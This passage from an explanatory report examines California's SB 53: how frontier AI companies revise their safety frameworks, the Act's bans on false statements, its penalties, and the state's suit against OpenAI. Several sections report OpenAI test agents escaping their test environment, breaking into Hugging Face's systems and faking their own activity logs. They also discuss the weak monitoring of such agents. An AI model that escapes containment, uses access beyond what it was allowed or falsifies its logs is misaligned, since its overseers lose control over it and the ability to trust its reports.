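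Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the update more favourably. A footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor did not match them, and the new policy left existing safeguards in place. They also preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. This is a reasonable defence of the decision, but it is little comfort to people who had relied on the promise, some of whom lost trust in the company's commitments.

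Anthropic announced that it was ending the pause commitment, but it did not mention some other changes. It removed its earlier promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It also replaced its detailed promises about security audits with a looser description of independent reviews in its Frontier Compliance Framework. Zhu counts the audit change as a relocation, and therefore among the loosened commitments. But the state can now enforce what remains of those promises, because it can enforce that framework.

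None of this is evidence that Anthropic broke section 22757.12(b), which probably does not apply to its voluntary policy. Even if the 30-day rule had applied, Anthropic would probably have met it, because it published the new policy and its reasons on the day the policy took effect. The Act would also have allowed the company to drop the pause commitment from a framework required by law.

### The changelog of Anthropic's compliance framework

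Readers can learn less about changes to the document that does fall under the Act. Anthropic revised its Frontier Compliance Framework three times by July 2026. The framework promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update, which goes a step beyond the statute. Zhu reproduces the entries:

| Version | Date | Main changes listed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 December 2025 | First version |
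| 1.1 | 2 March 2026 | Revised risk tiers in all four risk categories; new tiers for harmful manipulation |
| 1.2 | 8 June 2026 | Revised thresholds for automated AI research and for new chemical or biological weapons |
| 2 | 24 July 2026 | Revised the automated research threshold again, to match the Responsible Scaling Policy |

Anthropic said it made the March revision to "better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". This may well satisfy the Act, which requires only a justification. But readers cannot tell from it whether the tiers became stricter or looser. They also cannot compare the new tiers with the old text, because Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions from the site that hosts the framework, as Zhu found. The Act does not prohibit removing old versions.

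For most revisions of the voluntary policy, by contrast, Anthropic publishes a redline, a copy that marks every change to the wording. Zhu checked the redline for version 3.1 and found that it showed all five material changes. The two written summaries published with it fully explained only three. Anthropic did not publish a redline for version 3.0.

### xAI's revision of June 2026

xAI's framework of 30 December 2025 states that it complies with SB 53. It also set numerical limits for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate had to be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. These limits were not necessarily demanding, since a model that lied in 49 percent of cases would have passed the second. But an outsider with the test results could check them.

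Six months later, xAI (2026) published a document with the same title but no numerical limits. xAI now promises to release a model only if it judges the risks "acceptable", after allowing a safety margin of unstated size. Some parts became stronger. In December, xAI promised security against a "motivated non-state actor", and the new document also covers insiders and state-sponsored attackers. Zhu counted 44 material changes, of which 24 loosened a commitment, ten strengthened one and ten were additions. Zhu found no changelog, announcement or other account of the revision, so neither silent rate can be calculated.

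xAI's December text was almost certainly its statutory framework, so whether xAI broke the 30-day rule depends on whether the June text replaced it. If it did, xAI had to publish a justification by 30 July at the latest, counting from the new text's effective date. Removing the limits for release would be a material change on almost any definition, and the new text's general remark that xAI may change its approach as it learns more hardly justifies removing them. A justification published elsewhere that a careful researcher could not find would probably not count as "clearly and conspicuously" published.

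However, the June text uses the terms of the EU code and does not mention California's Act. xAI may have written it for Europe and kept the December text in force for California, in which case it made no modification under the Act. The two texts share a title, and an older copy of xAI's *Trust & Safety* page refers to a single "Frontier AI Framework". Both are evidence against this reading, but neither is conclusive. xAI's parent company, SpaceX, knew of the Act, since it had listed the law among xAI's regulatory risks in a stock market filing in May, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026).

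### The European rules and the proposal to list every change

The EU code requires somewhat more than California does. According to Zhu, companies that sign it must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months and attach a changelog to each update, explaining how and why the framework changed. They must also send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. The office can therefore compare the old and new texts, which California's rules do not guarantee that any agency can do. For companies that write one document for both systems, a sample framework by METR (2025) includes sections on update triggers and a changelog.

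Zhu argues that neither system goes far enough, because a company can explain a change to its framework in a line as general as Microsoft's. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. Anthropic already does something close to this for its public safety goals. In July 2026, it recorded that it had replaced a 90-day deadline for updating the public version of Claude's constitution, which describes how its models should behave, and gave both the old and new rules.

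The main argument for letting companies revise their frameworks quickly is that frameworks go out of date. Williams and Freund do not expect current ones to remain suitable as capabilities grow, and Anthropic calls its policy a "living document". A company that discovers a flaw in a threshold should not have to wait months to correct it. This is a good argument against requiring approval or long advance notice, but a much weaker one against requiring a list of changes, which a company could publish afterwards with the justification it already has to provide.

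A list would have other drawbacks. Companies would have to decide which changes were material and the direction of each, and 54 of the changes in Zhu's study went in both directions. If a company risked a penalty for every omission or wrong label, it might write fewer and vaguer commitments, which the Act already allows. Zhu suggests that a redline would satisfy the duty, but the redline for version 3.1 did not show the direction of two of its five changes, so it would meet only part of the proposed duty.

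A narrower rule could avoid most of these disputes by requiring companies to publish a redline with every revision and keep all earlier versions online. Software can produce a redline in minutes, and readers could judge for themselves which changes were material. Reading a redline would take more work than reading a list, especially for a revision as large as Anthropic's in February 2026. But readers could at least check whether the March changes to Anthropic's compliance framework made the risk tiers stricter or looser.

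## False statements, penalties and the first year of enforcement

SB 53 allows a company to weaken its framework, but section 22757.12(e) bans two kinds of materially false or misleading statements. No frontier developer, whatever its revenue, may make such statements about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or about how it manages that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make them about how they implement or comply with their frameworks.

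The bans also apply outside the documents that the Act requires, so a chief executive could break them in an interview, a blog post or testimony to Congress. A statement can also be misleading even if it is literally true. If a company announced that outside experts had tested a model for biological risks but did not mention that they had only one afternoon, readers would probably overestimate how thorough the testing was.

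Whether a false statement is banned depends more on its subject than on where it appears. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for children falls outside both bans because it concerns neither catastrophic risk nor the framework. Leaving an unannounced change out of a changelog is probably not a false statement, unless the company presents the changelog as complete.

### "Materially" and the good-faith exception

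The California Legislature did not define "materially" here either. If courts borrowed the test from securities law, a false statement would be material if a reasonable reader would consider it important. Giving the wrong date for a safety test would rarely meet that standard, but claiming a test that never took place would.

The bans do not apply to a statement that a company made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a company's framework requires it to test, before release, whether each model could help someone make biological weapons. Managers skip the test to meet a deadline, and the company writes in its system card that it followed the framework. That statement breaks the law because it is false, it concerns an important safeguard, and the people who made it knew the truth, so they did not make it in good faith.

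Suppose the company runs the test properly and reports that the model is below its threshold. Three months later, a researcher finds a way of prompting the model that brings out the dangerous ability. The company's statement was wrong, but it was honest and based on competent work, so the exception should protect it.

The company must have acted both in good faith and reasonably. An executive who sincerely repeats a safety claim without checking it with anyone is acting in good faith but not reasonably. It also helps a company to be open about a doubtful reading of its framework. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, for instance, OpenAI had explained its reading in the system card, so it would be hard to show that it misled anyone about its compliance, even if the reading was wrong.

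### Penalties and two gaps in the wording

Under section 22757.15, a court can impose a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. The section has no rule for counting violations, so a court might treat one false claim repeated in ten blog posts as one violation or as ten. For a company with $500 million in revenue, roughly the smallest the section covers, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The section provides only for money penalties and has no provision for court orders to correct a statement or stop a practice.

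Some of the Act's duties have no penalty attached, or have one only for large developers:

| Duty | Who has it | Penalty in section 22757.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework, and any modified version with a justification | Large frontier developers | Yes |
| Comply with the framework | Large frontier developers | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Yes |
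| Review the framework every year | Large frontier developers | None listed |
| Publish a transparency report with a new model | All frontier developers | Large developers only |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Large developers only |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Large developers only |
| Keep redacted text for five years | All frontier developers | None listed |

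The Act's penalty for false statements appears not to cover smaller frontier developers. A well-funded startup could train a frontier model before it had much revenue, and if it then lied about the model's dangers, it would break the law without facing the penalty. Legislators told courts to construe the Act liberally, but they also defined "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" separately, so a court could hardly treat the two as the same.

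The Attorney General could probably still sue over a breach of SB 53 under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices in general, because SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws in place. The penalties per violation under the Unfair Competition Law are far lower.

The requirement that a framework cover how the company updates it partly closes the gap for missed annual reviews. A company that promises a yearly review in its framework and then misses one has failed to comply with the framework, and section 22757.15 covers that failure. A company that describes its reviews more vaguely might avoid a penalty, but if it claimed to have held a review that never happened, it would be making a false statement about its compliance.

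The lack of a penalty for destroying redacted text may matter more in practice, because a company with something to hide might rather face a dispute over missing records than hand over the text.

### The July 2026 intrusion and the reporting threshold

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI itself disclosed the incident. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

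The incident clearly did not meet most parts of the definition of a critical safety incident. It caused no known deaths or injuries, so it did not qualify as a harmful loss of control, and the damage was far below the level of a catastrophe. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

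It is harder to say whether the rule on deception applies. Mission Local reported that independent investigators found the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, but the Act excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test. If OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability and not to provoke deception, the exclusion for evaluations arguably did not apply. The state would then have had to decide whether the faked logs showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Snow's remark does not make clear which condition the state considered unmet. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local only that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

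Snow's answer does not show whether OpenAI followed its framework. The reporting duty depends largely on the resulting harm or danger, while the duty to comply depends on what the company promised and did. If a company promised to monitor its test agents continuously and then switched the monitoring off, it would break its framework even if the agents did nothing wrong. A company that kept every promise could also have an incident it had to report.

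Proving a breach would require showing that OpenAI broke a specific promise, and its Frontier Governance Framework contains few firm ones about internal use. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether "anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into the incident in September. He then served a subpoena on OpenAI (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's for-profit arm.

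The suit does not appear to rely on SB 53. The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the law on public nuisance, which covers conduct that interferes with a whole community's rights. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary of the full complaint posted on the forum LessWrong, does not list the Act among the grounds either. According to Vinyas, Bonta argues that OpenAI competed unfairly by creating a public nuisance, deceiving the public, and developing highly capable models without safeguards to match the risk.

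The deception claim concerns OpenAI's statements about its testing. California Attorney General Bonta alleges that the company assured the public that it tested experimental models in secure environments, under strict control and constant oversight. He alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. When he announced the suit, Bonta accused the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

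According to Xinhua, Bonta also alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but told investigators there had been more than 80. He told reporters that the company had failed to give detailed information about dozens of the incidents, according to *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026).

These allegations come close to what section 22757.12(e) prohibits, and Bonta's reason for not using that section is not publicly known. One likely reason is that he wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices. The Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law allow such orders, while section 22757.15 offers only penalties. Under SB 53, he would also have to connect OpenAI's statements to catastrophic risk or to the company's framework, and OpenAI could invoke the good-faith exception.

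The choice could lower the penalties. Bonta seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But the court might count many more violations, and Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices.

He also reportedly alleges that OpenAI failed to carry out the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework. This detail comes from an AI-assisted report, Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), and deserves some caution. If it is correct, the general law has a further advantage for Bonta, because it also covers deception about voluntary policies. By July, OpenAI had named a different document as its framework under SB 53, so it could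 have argued in response to a claim under SB 53 that the Preparedness Framework was voluntary.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals.

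The point about other labs has some support. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents soon after OpenAI did. Evaluators such as METR have also told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026). But a problem shared across the industry does not disprove the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions. No court has yet ruled on that charge.

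### OpenAI's request to strengthen the Act

On 21 August, three months before the suit, OpenAI asked California legislators to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). A year earlier, Lehane had asked Newsom to accept federal or European commitments in place of state requirements.

OpenAI wanted the Act to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to seek changes to the Act.

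The proposed definition of a serious incident covered only conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face intrusion would almost certainly have qualified. The definition would have excluded an agent that defaced a public website without reaching anything confidential. It would also have excluded an attack on OpenAI's own research systems, unless the attack exposed an outsider's information.

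Nathan Calvin of Encode welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. He also called OpenAI's statement about supporting SB 53 "a little funny", given how the company had behaved while the bill was pending. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider offered a more cynical reading, that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. The Next Web noted that Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such attacks 18 days before OpenAI's request.

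OpenAI's commercial interest is a reason to examine the proposal's wording closely, but not to reject it. A duty to monitor models during training would apply to every covered competitor, including those that would not do it voluntarily.

California's regular legislative session ended on 31 August, ten days after OpenAI published its request, and legislators do not appear to have amended the Act in that time. In September, Newsom's spokesperson responded to criticism of SB 53 by saying that it was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but did not point to any update, according to Mission Local. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on the Act's definitions are due by 1 January 2027, but they concern which models and developers the Act covers and need not address which incidents companies must report.

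### Who can check a company's claims

SB 53 does not require an independent audit, so outside checks depend heavily on what a company allows. A large developer must disclose in its transparency reports how much third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a model, but it can report that they were not involved.

A company can heavily restrict a voluntary check, as OpenAI did in the investigation into the July incident. It gave researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, access to its records, but limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. Mission Local reported that the researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. They could learn a great deal about the agents' behaviour, but much less about whether OpenAI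 had kept its promises.

The state can investigate, but the Attorney General complains that OpenAI gave him little useful material in response to his subpoenas. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use. Both are exempt from public records requests. From 2027, the office must publish yearly figures on the incidents it has reviewed, but without identifying the companies, so outsiders could not use the figures to check whether a particular company had reported an incident.

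Employees may know more than these outsiders. Staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents can report to the Attorney General if they have reasonable cause to believe their company has violated the Act. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and update them monthly on any investigation. Other employees lack these protections, but California's general whistleblower law covers them.

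Illinois has gone further than California with a law, signed in July 2026, that requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law with this requirement. Many of the same companies operate in both states, so an audit for Illinois could reveal problems that matter in California. But the audit might not test everything a company promised in its California framework, and California's Attorney General might still have to obtain the results.

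### Federal preemption

A federal law could preempt, or override, some or all of these rules. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. For example, if a defence contract prohibited a company from disclosing how it tested a model, the company would not have to disclose those details under the Act.

In September 2026, the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI, according to Mission Local. The Next Web reported in August that Congress was deadlocked and the Trump administration was trying to stop states from regulating AI on their own. Overriding a state statute takes a valid federal law or a regulation based on one, not just an administration's opposition, so SB 53 remains in force.

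OpenAI has called for states to adopt compatible protections that would eventually become a national standard. Lehane wants Congress to pass a law with mandatory safety standards and a way to pause development, and expects a chance to do so in early 2027. A federal law that covered only incident reporting might leave California's framework duties in place. One that overrode all state laws specific to AI would end those duties, but might still allow suits like Bonta's, because unfair competition and nuisance laws apply to every kind of business.
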